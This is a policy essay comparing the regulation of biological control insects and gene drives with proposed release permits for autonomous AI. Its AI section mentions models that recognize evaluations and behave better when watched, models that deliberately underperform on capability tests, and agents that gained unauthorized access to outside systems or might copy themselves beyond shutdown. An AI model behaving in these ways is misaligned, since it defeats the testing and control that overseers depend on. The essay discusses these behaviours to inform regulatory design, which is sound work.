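The other case the review considers hypothetical is the tamarisk beetle's effect on the southwestern willow flycatcher. The review found no reports linking defoliation to nest failure, although its literature search ran to May 2012 and nest success at St George had already collapsed in 2009, when beetles stripped the trees. A review can therefore miss harm even to an endangered bird that biologists are monitoring closely.

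The St John's wort beetle has a mixed record for the same reason. Suckling and Sforza report that its success made several other weeds worse, including yellow starthistle, the target of *Ceratapion basicorne*. They rate this indirect harm as moderate to major.

The critics also argue that strict rules may have produced the good record. Reviews count only released agents, so they can't show what the rejected ones would have done. Hinz and colleagues themselves suggest that better tests, stricter rules or both could explain the decline in attacks. One would expect a low rate of harm whether the rules are working well or are far too strict.

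Agents that spread to new countries by themselves or by accident offer a partial test of screening, because officials there hadn't approved them. Of 67 such agents, 14 (21 percent) attacked non-target plants in those countries, compared with 13 percent of all intentionally released agents. The difference is consistent with screening that works, but the numbers are small enough that it could be chance. Agents that spread well may also be more likely to reach new plants.

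### Evidence that would separate the two views

More systematic surveys would help most, as long as researchers also publish the results for agents that did no harm. Existing surveys are too small to show that serious harm is as rare as the reviews suggest. The reviews record no agent that has reduced a native plant population in New Zealand. But even if none of the 33 surveyed agents has done so, the rate of serious harm could be as high as about 9 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 surveyed agents with no serious harm among them.

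No single country has released that many, so researchers would need to combine surveys that use the same definitions. Each survey would need to run for several years, preferably including years when the agent is abundant. Hinz and colleagues suggest that experiments after release could be cheaper. Researchers can set out plants that the agent harmed in laboratory tests and see whether it attacks them in the open. Where scientists have tried this, the original predictions have proved accurate or too cautious, which supports those who want looser rules.

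Evidence about the insects that regulators reject is the hardest to obtain, but some of these insects reach a country anyway and others are approved elsewhere. The ragweed beetle is an especially useful case because it developed on sunflower in the laboratory but reached Europe anyway. If it leaves sunflower crops and native plants alone for many years, it will strengthen the case that regulators give too much weight to laboratory feeding. The refusals will look justified if similar insects often attack the plants that worried regulators.

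Indirect effects need a different kind of study, in which researchers start counting birds, mice and competing plants before the release. New Zealand's proposed online register of releases could help researchers choose where to look, but the counts would still need funding.

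## Applying biological control rules to gene drives

Regulators of biological control agents can learn from hundreds of past releases, but nobody has yet released a gene drive into the wild. A gene drive is a genetic element that more than half of an animal's offspring inherit, so it can spread through a population even if it harms the animals that carry it. Researchers hope to use drives against malaria mosquitoes, crop pests and invasive mammals. As with a classical biological control agent, a release at one site could affect a species across its whole range, and it may be impossible to stop afterward.

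### How a drive spreads

An animal normally has two copies of each gene and passes one, at random, to each offspring. A variant that doesn't affect survival or breeding therefore stays about as common. In many gene drives, scientists attach the variant to CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA. When an animal inherits the drive from only one parent, CRISPR acts in the cells that make eggs or sperm, cutting the matching place on the chromosome inherited from the other parent. The cell repairs the cut by copying in the drive, so nearly all the offspring inherit it.

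Suppose the drive makes up a fraction *q* of all copies of the gene, and an animal with one copy passes it to a fraction *d* of its offspring. If animals mate at random and the drive does no harm, its frequency in the next generation is:

*q*′ = *q*² + 2*dq*(1 − *q*)

The first term comes from animals with two copies and the second from animals with one. Under ordinary inheritance *d* is 0.5, and the formula reduces to *q*′ = *q*. The table starts from a release that brings the variant to 1 percent.

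| Generation | Ordinary inheritance (*d* = 0.5) | Moderate drive (*d* = 0.75) | Perfect drive (*d* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.2% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1% | 4.9% | 14.9% |
| 6 | 1% | 10.6% | 47.4% |
| 8 | 1% | 21.9% | 92.4% |
| 10 | 1% | 41.1% | Over 99.9% |

A perfect drive roughly doubles in frequency each generation while it is rare. Releasing a hundredth as many animals would therefore delay its spread by only about seven generations, so a small release of such a drive is not much safer than a large one.

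The doubling also lets a drive spread while it harms its carriers. If animals with one copy leave 20 percent fewer offspring, an ordinary variant becomes about a fifth less common each generation, but a perfect drive still becomes about 60 percent more common (2 × 0.8 = 1.6). A perfect drive fails to spread from a low frequency only if it reduces carriers' offspring by half or more.

Target Malaria, a research consortium based at Imperial College London and Oxford, wants to use this property to suppress mosquitoes. News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* describes the consortium's drive, which targets a gene called *doublesex*, leaves females unable to produce eggs, and has controlled mosquitoes in large cages for a year. If the drive sterilized every female that carried it, only males would pass it on, and the loss through females would cancel the doubling.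 So the sterility has to fall mainly on females with two copies, which are rare until the drive is common. A newer version, published in December 2025, also makes most of the offspring male and eliminated caged populations.

### Drives that stay local or fade

The drives in the table are self-sustaining and can spread wherever the species interbreeds. Researchers are also designing drives with built-in limits. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Additional voluntary guidance materials to support case-by-case risk assessments* (2024), written by an expert group for regulators, covers several of these designs.

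A high-threshold drive spreads only if it is already common. Designers can achieve this by making animals with one copy less fit than animals with two copies or none. Suppose single-copy animals leave half as many offspring as the other two groups, which do equally well. The drive then takes over if it starts above 50 percent and disappears if it starts below. If migrants brought it to 5 percent in a neighboring population, it would fall below 3 percent in one generation.

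A split drive is meant to fade. Scientists put the genes for the cutting enzyme and its guide molecule in different parts of the genome, and the drive works only in animals that inherit both. The drive doesn't make the enzyme's gene more likely to be inherited, so the two genes become separated over the generations. Scientists can also aim a drive at a gene variant found only in one isolated population.

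Local drives generally need larger or repeated releases, and their limits could also fail. The expert group treats local and unlimited drives as ends of a spectrum because ecology affects how far any drive spreads. The tamarisk beetles also had a biological limit, which natural selection weakened within a few years. Regulators should therefore ask how a drive would behave if its limit failed.

### What carries over from biological control

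A gene drive, like a biological control agent, has a target, may affect other species, and will cross borders if its host does. The expert group suggests that regulators draw on experience with biological control agents and invasive species, partly because that experience shows how hard it is to predict a new organism's effects. Where no unmodified organism is a useful comparison, the group suggests assessing the modified animal much as regulators would assess an alien species.

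Researchers also test gene drives in an order familiar from biological control. They start with worst-case conditions in the laboratory and move to more realistic tests if they find a possible hazard. No-choice tests of weed agents follow the same reasoning.

The centrifugal test list can be adapted for gene drives. Because a drive reaches other species by interbreeding, not by eating them as a weed agent does, the list should start with the relatives that can mate with the target. More than 30 of about 500 *Anopheles* mosquito species carry human malaria. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity, some groups of closely related species include both disease carriers and harmless species, and some of these can produce fertile hybrids. The list could still be much shorter than one for a weevil, because a drive can't pass to a species with which its carriers never produce fertile young.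 It would not cover indirect effects, such as a predator losing its food.

### What doesn't carry over

Researchers could survey the cabomba weevil in its native South America, but a new gene drive has no native range where it can be studied. Its developers have to rely on cage experiments and mathematical models, and News Ghana's *Inside the science* describes Target Malaria using both to predict how a drive would spread. The expert group warns that the models' accuracy may still be unknown when a regulator has to decide on a field release.

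A drive's effects can also change after release. A mutation in the target gene can stop CRISPR from cutting it, which makes the mosquito resistant to the drive. Other drives carry an extra gene meant to keep mosquitoes from transmitting malaria without killing them. If that gene stopped working or became separated from the drive, the drive could keep spreading without blocking transmission. The malaria parasite could also evolve to overcome the gene's effect.

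A third difference is that the target may be native. Supporters of classical biological control can usually argue that they are restoring something because the target is foreign, but Africa's main malaria mosquitoes are native to the continent. Federica Bernardini, a Target Malaria researcher, told News Ghana that studies suggest these mosquitoes aren't keystone species and that other insects may fill similar roles. That is encouraging, but the claim comes from within the project and would need independent confirmation.

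The benefits could also be far larger than those of controlling a weed. Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024. If a drive would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 61,000 more deaths. That strengthens the case for paying for faster tests, but it doesn't show that the drive would work. The expert group wants regulators to compare drives with alternatives such as bed nets and vaccines. Under the World Health Organization (WHO) approach it cites, regulators might ask whether a modified mosquito "causes more harm" than current practice. New Zealand's minimum standards are stricter, because they rule out certain harms however bad the alternatives are.

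### The gap between two sets of rules

The 1995 FAO code could be applied to engineered organisms "if required", but the IPPC excluded living modified organisms from its 2005 standard. International rules on those organisms come mainly from the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, an agreement under the Convention on Biological Diversity. Two insects that suppress the same pest can therefore fall under different rules if only one has an engineered gene.

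The protocol's main safeguard is advance informed agreement. Before anyone first ships a modified organism to a country for release, that country must receive information about it and consent. The country may refuse even if the science is uncertain, and it may take social and economic effects into account. A government therefore has firmer support for refusing an engineered insect than for refusing an ordinary agent, where it may have to justify the refusal under trade law.

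This procedure suits shipments of modified seed better than insects that fly across a border. Third World Network, a campaign group, argues that gene drives make such crossings almost inevitable and undermine existing consent procedures. A separate article of the protocol, on unintentional movements, requires a country to notify and consult its neighbors if a release is likely to cause them significant harm. But the releasing country makes the first judgment about harm, and the neighbors have no veto. They would be better informed than Mexico was about the cactus moth but have little more power to prevent the release.

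A supplementary agreement on liability covers damage from modified organisms in the countries that have joined it. The damage must be significant and measurable, preferably against a scientific baseline. A country that has never counted its mosquitoes or their predators could struggle to prove damage.

### Testing in phases, and where to stop

In 2016, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine recommended testing gene drives in phases. Their committee found too little evidence at the time to support releasing any drive. It also wanted public engagement to begin early enough to affect decisions, though engagement doesn't require the public's agreement.

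The WHO framework of 2021, as the Convention on Biological Diversity summarizes it, has four phases:

1. laboratory studies, then larger indoor cages;
2. confined field trials or small, isolated releases;
3. staged open releases;
4. surveillance after the drive is in use.

Officials can, in principle, stop at each phase. For a self-sustaining drive, WHO accepts that the last three phases may be hard to tell apart, because a small trial can become a full release by itself. It therefore doesn't require semi-field tests for these drives, so the decision depends heavily on laboratory results. By the earlier calculation, a perfect drive could go from 1 percent to over 90 percent of a well-mixed population in eight generations. If a generation took a month, officials would have less than a year to collect the results, agree on what they meant and act.

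Under the protocol's guidance, researchers should define "limits of concern" in advance, meaning results that would require further study or end the testing. Before any release outside containment, regulators should also consider whether anyone could halt further releases, destroy the released mosquitoes or limit the damage. This is an improvement on ISPM 3, which has no such step. But ending releases would not stop a self-sustaining drive, just as cancelling APHIS's permits did not stop the tamarisk beetles. Scientists are working on reversible drives, but a remedy that relied on a second engineered insect would need its own assessment.

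One partial solution is to release a related self-limiting strain first. This trial could show how far the mosquitoes travel and how well they compete for mates, and less of the genetic modification would remain in the wild if something went wrong. But it could not show how a self-sustaining drive would evolve over many years.

### Whose consent

The expert group is more demanding on consent than either version of ISPM 3. It highly recommends that developers obtain the prior and informed consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected, even for an experimental release. But it later asks only that consent "is sought", in line with national law and "as appropriate". Under that wording, a government could seek consent, fail to get it and still release the drive. Ngāi Tahu, which wants the Crown to need its agreement, would presumably accept only the first recommendation.

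The type of drive determines whether a consent rule can work. With a reliable high-threshold drive, developers might be able to identify the affected communities and ask for their consent. A self-sustaining drive could reach people across the mosquito's entire range, and some mosquitoes travel hundreds of kilometers on the wind. Agreement from villages near the release site would be far too little, but requiring every community's agreement would probably prevent the release. Regional decisions by groups of governments are a possible compromise, although a government's agreement doesn't mean its people agree.

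None of this guidance is binding. The protocol's parties welcomed it on 30 October 2024 and invited governments to use it, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Risk assessment and risk management* (2024). They also asked decision makers to consider the related issues it covers, including consent, liability and movement across borders. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *Outcome Statement* (2024) called the meeting's outcomes a turning point, but campaigners at Third World Network doubted how far the guidance could help officials protect biodiversity. The parties met again in Yerevan in October 2026 and adopted further decisions on synthetic biology and the risk assessment of modified organisms, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

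### Burkina Faso stops Target Malaria

Target Malaria hopes to begin field trials by 2030 in an African country where malaria is common. Burkina Faso suspended the project's work there in August 2025 and later ended the project. UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves* reports that the authorities cited biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. Target Malaria replied that its team had complied with national law since 2012.

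Burkina Faso's government could still stop the project because no gene drive had been released into the wild. But Target Malaria is also studying mosquitoes and consulting communities in neighboring Ghana. If Ghana ever approved a self-sustaining drive, mosquitoes could carry it north, and Burkina Faso's refusal might have as little effect as Cuba's refusal of the cactus moth.

In a more cautious step, two national bodies in Uganda approved the import of a modified mosquito that produces mostly male offspring but has no gene drive. The Uganda Virus Research Institute is studying it under controlled conditions.

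African experts disagree about how to proceed with gene drives. Ali Tapsoba, who represents a coalition in Burkina Faso that monitors biotechnology, wants a moratorium because the ecological effects could be unpredictable. Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's disease control agency, thinks countries should assess the evidence themselves, own the data and make the final decision. He has also asked who would be liable for harm and whether anyone could stop a release. In May 2026, about 50 experts from 15 African countries met in Accra to discuss regulation. A regional procedure would be most useful if governments agreed on it before any of them had to decide whether to approve a gene drive.

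### New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill

New Zealand law avoids the gap in international rules because the Hazardous Substances and New Organisms (HSNO) Act covers both imported biological control agents, such as weevils, and genetically modified organisms. A gene drive would need to meet the same minimum standards as a biological control agent for weeds. A full approval would also carry no controls, which is a much more serious weakness for a gene drive than for a weed control agent because no one has observed a gene drive organism in the wild.

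The Gene Technology Bill, which the government proposed in late 2024, would separate the two. A regulator within the Environmental Protection Authority would assess applications to use modified organisms outdoors. Radio New Zealand reported in May 2026 that the bill had stalled before its second reading, although a parliamentary committee had recommended in October 2025 that it proceed. Most of the 15,000 public submissions opposed the bill.

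The governing parties could not agree on the bill. New Zealand First wanted stronger protection for people and the environment, while ACT objected to the proposed Māori advisory committee. Labour, in opposition, criticized the bill for combining widely supported uses, such as medical research, with much riskier outdoor ones. That criticism is fair for gene drives, since a modified microbe in a sealed tank raises few of the same questions. The general election is scheduled for 7 November 2026 (Almeida, 2026, *2026 Election Q&A*), so this bill could lapse, as could the HSNO amendment bill.

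New Zealand has an unusually strong interest in gene drives because introduced predators kill so many of its native birds. The Otago Daily Times' *Getting up to speed with gene tech* mentions scenarios from Royal Society Te Apārangi, the national science academy, for using drives against wasps, possums, rats and stoats. New Zealand's possums came from Australia, where they are native. A few possums that crossed the Tasman Sea in cargo could take a self-sustaining drive back to Australia, so Australia would have at least as good a claim to be consulted as Mexico had over the cactus moth.

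## Release permits as a model for authorizing autonomous AI

A gene drive works inside an animal, so regulators can start from rules written for animals. An autonomous AI system is software, so it resembles a biological control agent less closely. Both act by themselves once released, and whoever authorizes the release has to rely mainly on tests in confinement. In the United States and Europe, however, the company that builds an AI system usually decides when to release it, and a permit would give that decision to somebody else.

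### Earlier comparisons between AI and released organisms

The closest comparison comes from a 2025 law article. Stone and Stone, in *Python Hunting*, liken abandoned AI robots to the Burmese pythons that pet owners and breeders probably released into Florida's Everglades. Florida requires a permit to release a non-native animal, and licenses people to import, keep and breed certain exotic species. Stone and Stone would apply similar licenses to the inventors, manufacturers and owners of high-risk robots, and would have regulators certify each design. Each robot would carry a tag, and its maker might have to post a bond to cover damage. Regulators could also require parts that wear out, so that an abandoned robot eventually stopped working. (Joshua Stone is also part-time general counsel to an AI security company, which could benefit from stricter rules.)

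Florida's rules are mainly meant to keep harmful animals out. Permits for biological control agents are closer to the choice an AI developer faces, because they cover organisms that people want to introduce and expect to be useful.

Other researchers, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, draw on evolutionary biology in an April 2026 paper that warns about "evolvable AI", meaning systems that reproduce, vary and pass on their traits. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, proposes restricting replication and treating variants of a model as genetic material. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they want humans to have complete control over AI reproduction, because imperfect control would favor the variants that escape it. The tamarisk beetles are a small example, since natural selection favored those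 that went dormant later.

Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) replies that evolution alone doesn't make AI selfish or dangerous, because the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat, but thinks Müller, Steels and Szathmáry overstate how close it is. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) answers that the possible damage is too serious and irreversible to wait for certainty. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry says he is open to regulation that reduces unacceptable risks. Both sides therefore care about who controls the copying of AI systems, and a permit is one way to keep that control.

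Other proposals draw on the rules for dangerous pathogens. Both *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) and *Catching bugs* discuss the US Federal Select Agent Program, which requires laboratories that hold certain pathogens and toxins to register with the government and accept inspections. APHIS, which also issues permits for insects used to control weeds, is one of the two agencies that register these laboratories. But the program is designed to keep organisms contained, so it offers little guidance on when to release one.

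None of these works uses permits for biological control agents as its model, so the version below is not an existing proposal.

### Who authorizes deployment in 2026

As of October 2026, AI developers normally authorize their own systems. Major developers have adopted voluntary "if-then" commitments, according to *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026). If a model reaches a specified dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before continuing. The developer usually sets the threshold, runs many of the tests and judges the results. In biological control, this would be like letting CSIRO issue its own permit for the cabomba weevil.

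Laws add some outside pressure. California's SB 53, which the same paper calls the first statute on the safety of frontier AI (the most capable models), requires developers to disclose their safety practices. Like NEPA, it relies heavily on disclosure. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers over general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and order its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it, but providers don't need its approval before releasing a model. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it leaves the decision with the companies. China's 2026 rules on ethical review require institutions to have ethics committees and tiered review procedures for AI.

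A government may be able to stop a release even if it has no regular procedure for approving one. A forum post, *The Next Ecology*, reports that the US government suspended access to the models Claude Fable and Mythos from 12 to 30 June 2026 on national security grounds, and delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 until 9 July. The post is not an official record, so these details need confirmation. If they are right, the government already has something like a veto, but developers can't know in advance what evidence would satisfy it.

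The largest gap may be in the regulation of AI companies' internal use of their own systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an April 2025 report from Apollo Research, points out that developers will use their most advanced systems internally first, and found that governance of this use "appears absent". Biological control is stricter, because researchers normally need a permit even to bring an insect into quarantine. The report also found that "deploy" could cover more than public release in most of the legal texts it examined, so some regulators might be able to oversee internal use under existing definitions.

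### Proposals to license frontier AI

The main licensing proposal models AI regulation on drug approval. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine what they call approval regulation, in which the government licenses a product only after its developer has run a required minimum of experiments. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works this way.

Carpenter and Ezell doubted that a simple approval regime would suit frontier AI. The "product" is hard to define, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some harms. The risks can spread beyond the original user, and many parties help build and run a system.

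Insect release permits are worth studying alongside drug approvals because they deal with risks that can spread. A drug acts mainly on the patient who agreed to take it, and its maker can usually withdraw it from sale. The cactus moth and the tamarisk beetle affected people who had not agreed to their release, and the insects could not be recalled.

*Certified Safe* (2024) is more favorable to approval regulation. It proposes two approval decisions for the largest AI projects, one before large-scale training and another before deployment. It also recommends steps for governments to take before any approval system begins. Governments have experience of licensing AI, since the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use it by 2024. But those devices mostly do one narrow job, which makes them much easier to test than a general-purpose agent.

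*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a less demanding alternative. Private bodies overseen by the government would certify developers that opted in, and those developers would gain protection from some lawsuits. The proposal rejects absolute control over AI development as unrealistic and aims for "a modicum of order". If certification cost developers more than the protection was worth, the scheme could go largely unused, as Australia's Biological Control Act has.

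More recent proposals rely on safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends safety cases for AI systems that carry out research, together with independent evaluation, monitoring and a power to suspend the system. It also recommends giving such systems more independence only in steps, as they prove reliable.

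In a safety case, a developer can argue that the system is incapable of serious harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the system wouldn't attempt it. CSIRO mainly argued that the cabomba weevil was incapable of serious harm, while the case for the tamarisk beetles depended on safeguards that failed.

As AI systems become more capable, developers will find it harder to argue that a system cannot cause harm, and they will have to rely more on safeguards. Reviewers should therefore ask what would happen if each safeguard failed, and whether a single event could defeat several at once. For example, one stolen password might disable both the monitoring and the shutdown control.

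### A release permit for AI

A permit for autonomous AI could combine the best parts of the regimes for biological control agents. The table compares each part with the nearest existing practice in AI.

| Part of the permit | Precedent in biological control | Nearest AI practice |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption against release | New Zealand's ban on unapproved new organisms | Developers' "if-then" commitments |
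| Dossier from the applicant | The FAO code's list of evidence | Reports that developers publish on a model's tests and risks |
| Outside review | New Zealand's independent committee | Tests by outside evaluators, usually by agreement with the developer |
| Right to be heard | New Zealand's hearings | None for most individual systems |
| Notice to other states | The FAO code's clause on neighboring countries | Notice to the European Commission about the most capable models |
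| Staged release | England's trial of the knotweed psyllid | Early access for selected users |
| Duty to monitor | New Zealand's conditional releases | Developers' monitoring of the systems they host |

A presumption against releasing any new software would be unworkable, so the rule needs a threshold. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest assessing five properties:

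- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances without a person;
- whether changes to its instructions, memory or tools persist;
- whether it can produce new variants, for example by rewriting its own code;
- whether rewards, markets or other pressures favor some variants over others;
- whether it can act on outside systems, such as websites, cloud services or robots.

A system that only summarizes documents would score low on most of these and wouldn't need a permit, while an agent that can start other agents and spend money online would. Regulators could offer faster approval for systems in between, as New Zealand does for organisms that are highly unlikely to establish.

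The dossier would contain the developer's test results, known failures, planned safeguards and emergency plan. Developers already publish some of this, but they normally decide what to include and whether the results are good enough. Under a permit system, the regulator could refuse to process an incomplete application, and outside reviewers could order additional tests. The reviewers would need direct access to the AI system, because a reviewer who sees only the developer's summary can check the reasoning but not the results.

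The right to be heard would change current practice the most. Some people would object that a system might malfunction, for example by damaging the websites it uses. Others, such as translators who might lose their work, would object to a system that works as intended, much like the beekeepers who didn't want Paterson's curse controlled.

Australia's practice of approving the target separately from the agent would help in authorizing autonomous AI. A public process could first decide whether autonomous systems should do a particular kind of work, such as approving loans or controlling a power grid. Technical reviewers would then decide whether a given system is safe enough to do it. The first decision could stand for many generations of models, so the public wouldn't have to attend a new hearing every few weeks.

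Notifying other states about a release is easy to justify, but it is hard to decide which states to notify. The range of an insect's host plants gives some idea of which countries to warn, whereas an AI system offered online may be available almost everywhere on the first day. Developers could send other countries a standard notice that describes the system's dangerous capabilities and names a contact for incidents, without giving those countries a veto. Experts at the International Dialogue on AI Safety, held in London in April 2026, recommended tiered oversight and international coordination to prevent the misuse of AI in biology.

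Staged release would limit the number of users, the number of agents running together or what the agents may do. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, give a reason to control the number of agents. In their theoretical model, a group of cooperating agents can be too small to sustain itself, while a larger group of the same agents keeps growing. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. Tests on a small group therefore can't guarantee that a large one is safe, so Crawley and Tanaka recommend deploying larger groups gradually in controlled environments and repeating the measurements for each new generation of models.

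The "toy theory" isn't meant as a precise forecast, but its general warning is sound. England's psyllid trial, with its small populations, had the same weakness. Each stage of an AI release should therefore be large enough to test something the previous stage couldn't.

Monitoring is the part of release permits that AI regulators could most easily improve on. An ecologist has to search for damaged plants, but the company that hosts an AI system can record what the system does. The permit should state which findings would trigger a pause and require the developer to report those findings to the regulator, because a company that finds a problem in its own records has a commercial reason to interpret it generously.

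### Systems that recognize a test

An insect in a quarantine laboratory doesn't know that it is being tested, but Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that some AI models can recognize when they are being evaluated, and that this awareness can make them behave better. A good test result might therefore not show how a model will behave in use.

Cage tests usually overstate the risk from an insect, but tests of an AI model are more likely to understate its risk if the model recognizes that it is being tested.

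*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) warns that testing advanced agents for extreme risks in real environments could itself cause irreversible harm. Researchers can test an insect in the open field in its native range, where it already lives, but an AI system, like a gene drive, has no such range.

Even a system that always behaves naturally could pass by chance. If it completes 3,000 independent tests without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at the 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a system that performed a million tasks a day would fail about 1,000 times a day. In their reply to Boudry, Müller and his co-authors similarly argue that evaluators can observe only what a complex system does, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures.

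The best response is to test what a system can do as well as what it chooses to do. No-choice tests of insects partly work this way. Evaluators can similarly remove an AI system's safeguards in a secure setting and try hard to draw out its most dangerous abilities. Regulators could then require controls that work even if the system misused every ability it had shown.

This only partly solves the problem because a model might deliberately perform badly on a test of its abilities. Evaluators can check for this, for example by training the model on the task or examining its internal workings, but neither method is certain to work. When reviewers can't rule out deliberate underperformance, the permit should limit what the system may do.

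### No settled equivalent of host range

The centrifugal method works for insects because plants have a family tree, but AI tasks have no accepted equivalent. A model that safely manages a calendar might not safely manage a bank account, and nobody can yet measure how closely related the two tasks are.

A model's abilities also depend on what people connect to it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that an apparently safe model can become dangerous once it has unrestricted tools or laboratory equipment. The same model could be harmless in a sealed test environment and dangerous inside a hospital's computer network, just as the cactus moth was far more dangerous in Mexico than in Australia.

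This problem has a better solution for AI than for insects, because an engineer can deny an AI system access to a payment service or a laboratory, while nobody can stop a released weevil from feeding on watershield. The regulator should therefore approve a deployment, meaning a particular model with stated tools, permissions and uses, and should treat any additional access as a change that may need approval. This also gives a workable answer to Carpenter and Ezell's question of what the product is.

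Reviewers would still have to choose test tasks. They could start with the approved use, move outward to other tasks that need the same tools, and then try deliberate misuse. They should also add a few "safeguard" tasks, as on Wapshere's original list, that seem unrelated but would be catastrophic if the system could do them. Reviewers would have to use judgment in moving outward, because no one has shown that AI failures cluster around similar tools as reliably as insects' hosts cluster in plant families. So a developer shouldn't be able to claim that safe performance on one task proves safety on the next.

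### Versions that change within weeks

The cabomba weevil has barely changed between CSIRO's tests in 2020 and 2026, whereas developers may update an AI model within weeks and soon replace it. APHIS took five years to approve a second strain of the knotweed psyllid, and Australia takes two years on average to decide on a weed agent. At that speed, an AI model would be obsolete before a regulator approved it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) argues that governance has to work at "software speed".

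Parts of an AI agent other than its model can also change. Rana and Singh describe an agent that improves its own instructions, skills and memory while it is running. If a permit covered only the original model, such an agent could become a different system without any new release.

Regulators could approve a range of changes in advance. A developer could correct minor faults without asking, but would need a new review if an update gave the system a dangerous capability, more independence or access to new tools. Rana and Singh propose that developers keep lineage records, which trace each version's instructions, memory, tools and modifications, and that each variant be digitally signed so that its approval can be revoked. New Zealand adopted a simpler form of this idea when it began requiring released insects to come from a tested source.

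Small updates can add up to a large change. Ten updates that each raise the risk by 10 percent would together make it about 2.6 times as high, even if each looked acceptable. The developer should therefore compare every new version with both the previous version and the last one that received a full review.

Fast review will also need more permanent staff than the review of biological control agents has ever had. A regulator without enough reviewers would either hold back harmless AI updates or approve updates without reading them.

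### Applicants that compete with each other

Many applicants for permits to release weed control agents are public institutes, such as CSIRO, that don't sell the insects. AI developers are mostly companies that compete with each other. Delayed approval of insects to control Paterson's curse cost farmers a great deal, but CSIRO didn't risk losing customers to a rival institute. An AI company that waits three months for a permit may lose business to a competitor that doesn't wait, so it has a stronger motive to present doubtful evidence favorably.

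Competition makes hearings harder too. Companies will want to keep details of their systems secret, and publishing some test results could help criminals. Rivals could also file objections just to delay each other, and a rule like New Zealand's, which currently lets any submitter force a hearing, would make this easy.

These arguments support changing the procedure, but they also strengthen the case for having one, because a profit-seeking applicant needs more outside scrutiny than a public institute does. The regulator should choose the evaluators and pay them from a fee charged to all applicants, so that no evaluator depends on pleasing a particular company. Independent reviewers with security clearance could see the confidential evidence, and the public could receive a summary with the reasons for the decision. The committee could accept written evidence from competitors without letting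 them require a hearing.

Companies also have more money than public institutes. A successful AI system can earn a lot, so its developer can reasonably pay for years of monitoring. If the government offered protection from lawsuits in return, it could copy the exception in Australia's Act that gives applicants a reason to disclose known risks.

A national permit can't solve competition between countries. If one country refuses a system and another allows it, the first may get the risks without the benefits, much as Cuba got the cactus moth after rejecting it. This is a serious objection to very slow or strict national rules, but a weaker one to a permit in a country with a large market, because that country can require the same permit from foreign companies that want to sell there.

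### Hosted systems and open weights

How a developer releases an AI system matters most to the comparison when it comes to permanence. Many developers keep a model on computers they control and let customers use it over the internet. A developer can switch off such a system, which makes it much easier to withdraw than an established insect.

Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which let anyone with suitable computers run the model. Once published, copies of the weights can't be recalled. Weights can also leak by accident, with the same result. According to GlobeSt's *A Roadmap for Regulating Generative AI* (2023), Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND research institute, noted that Meta had been unable to remove a leaked version of its LLaMA model from the internet.

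New Zealand's distinction between conditional and full release approvals applies well to AI. Offering a model as a hosted service resembles a conditional release, and publishing its weights resembles a full one. A regulator should therefore demand stronger evidence before a developer publishes a model's weights than before it offers the same model as a hosted service.

Shutting down an AI system stops future actions but doesn't undo earlier ones, such as a payment it made or a file it deleted. According to Stone and Stone, the EU's AI Act accounts for this by barring officials from treating harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible when they classify a system's risk.

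A shutdown might also come too late. In 2026, AI agents gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during tests. If an agent had already started a copy elsewhere, or a thief had taken the weights, shutting down the developer's own computers would not stop every copy. A company may also hesitate to switch off a service that hospitals or banks depend on.

A developer that asks for easier treatment because its system is hosted should therefore have to show that the shutdown works. With the invented figures from the earlier example on permanence, releasing at once is better than testing first only if a bad release could be undone more than about 83 percent of the time. The example shows that an unreliable off switch doesn't justify skipping a test, though the exact number doesn't matter. Regulators could require regular shutdown drills, including one in which the developer assumes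 that an AI agent has already lost contact with its normal controls.

Supporters of open weights can fairly reply that a published model doesn't breed, and that it spreads only if people copy and run it. Many of those people will switch to a better model when one appears. Open weights also let independent researchers examine a system without the developer's permission, the kind of outside scrutiny a permit is meant to provide. But anyone who saved an old model can still use it, and anyone with the weights can try to remove its safeguards.

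Staged release could preserve much of that benefit. A developer could first offer a model as a monitored hosted service, then apply to publish the weights after several months. This would work better than conditional release does for a weevil, because the developer can keep the weights on its own computers until the trial ends. The second application would need tests of versions from which reviewers had removed the safeguards, because months of safe use under the developer's controls would reveal little about what other people could do with the model without those controls.
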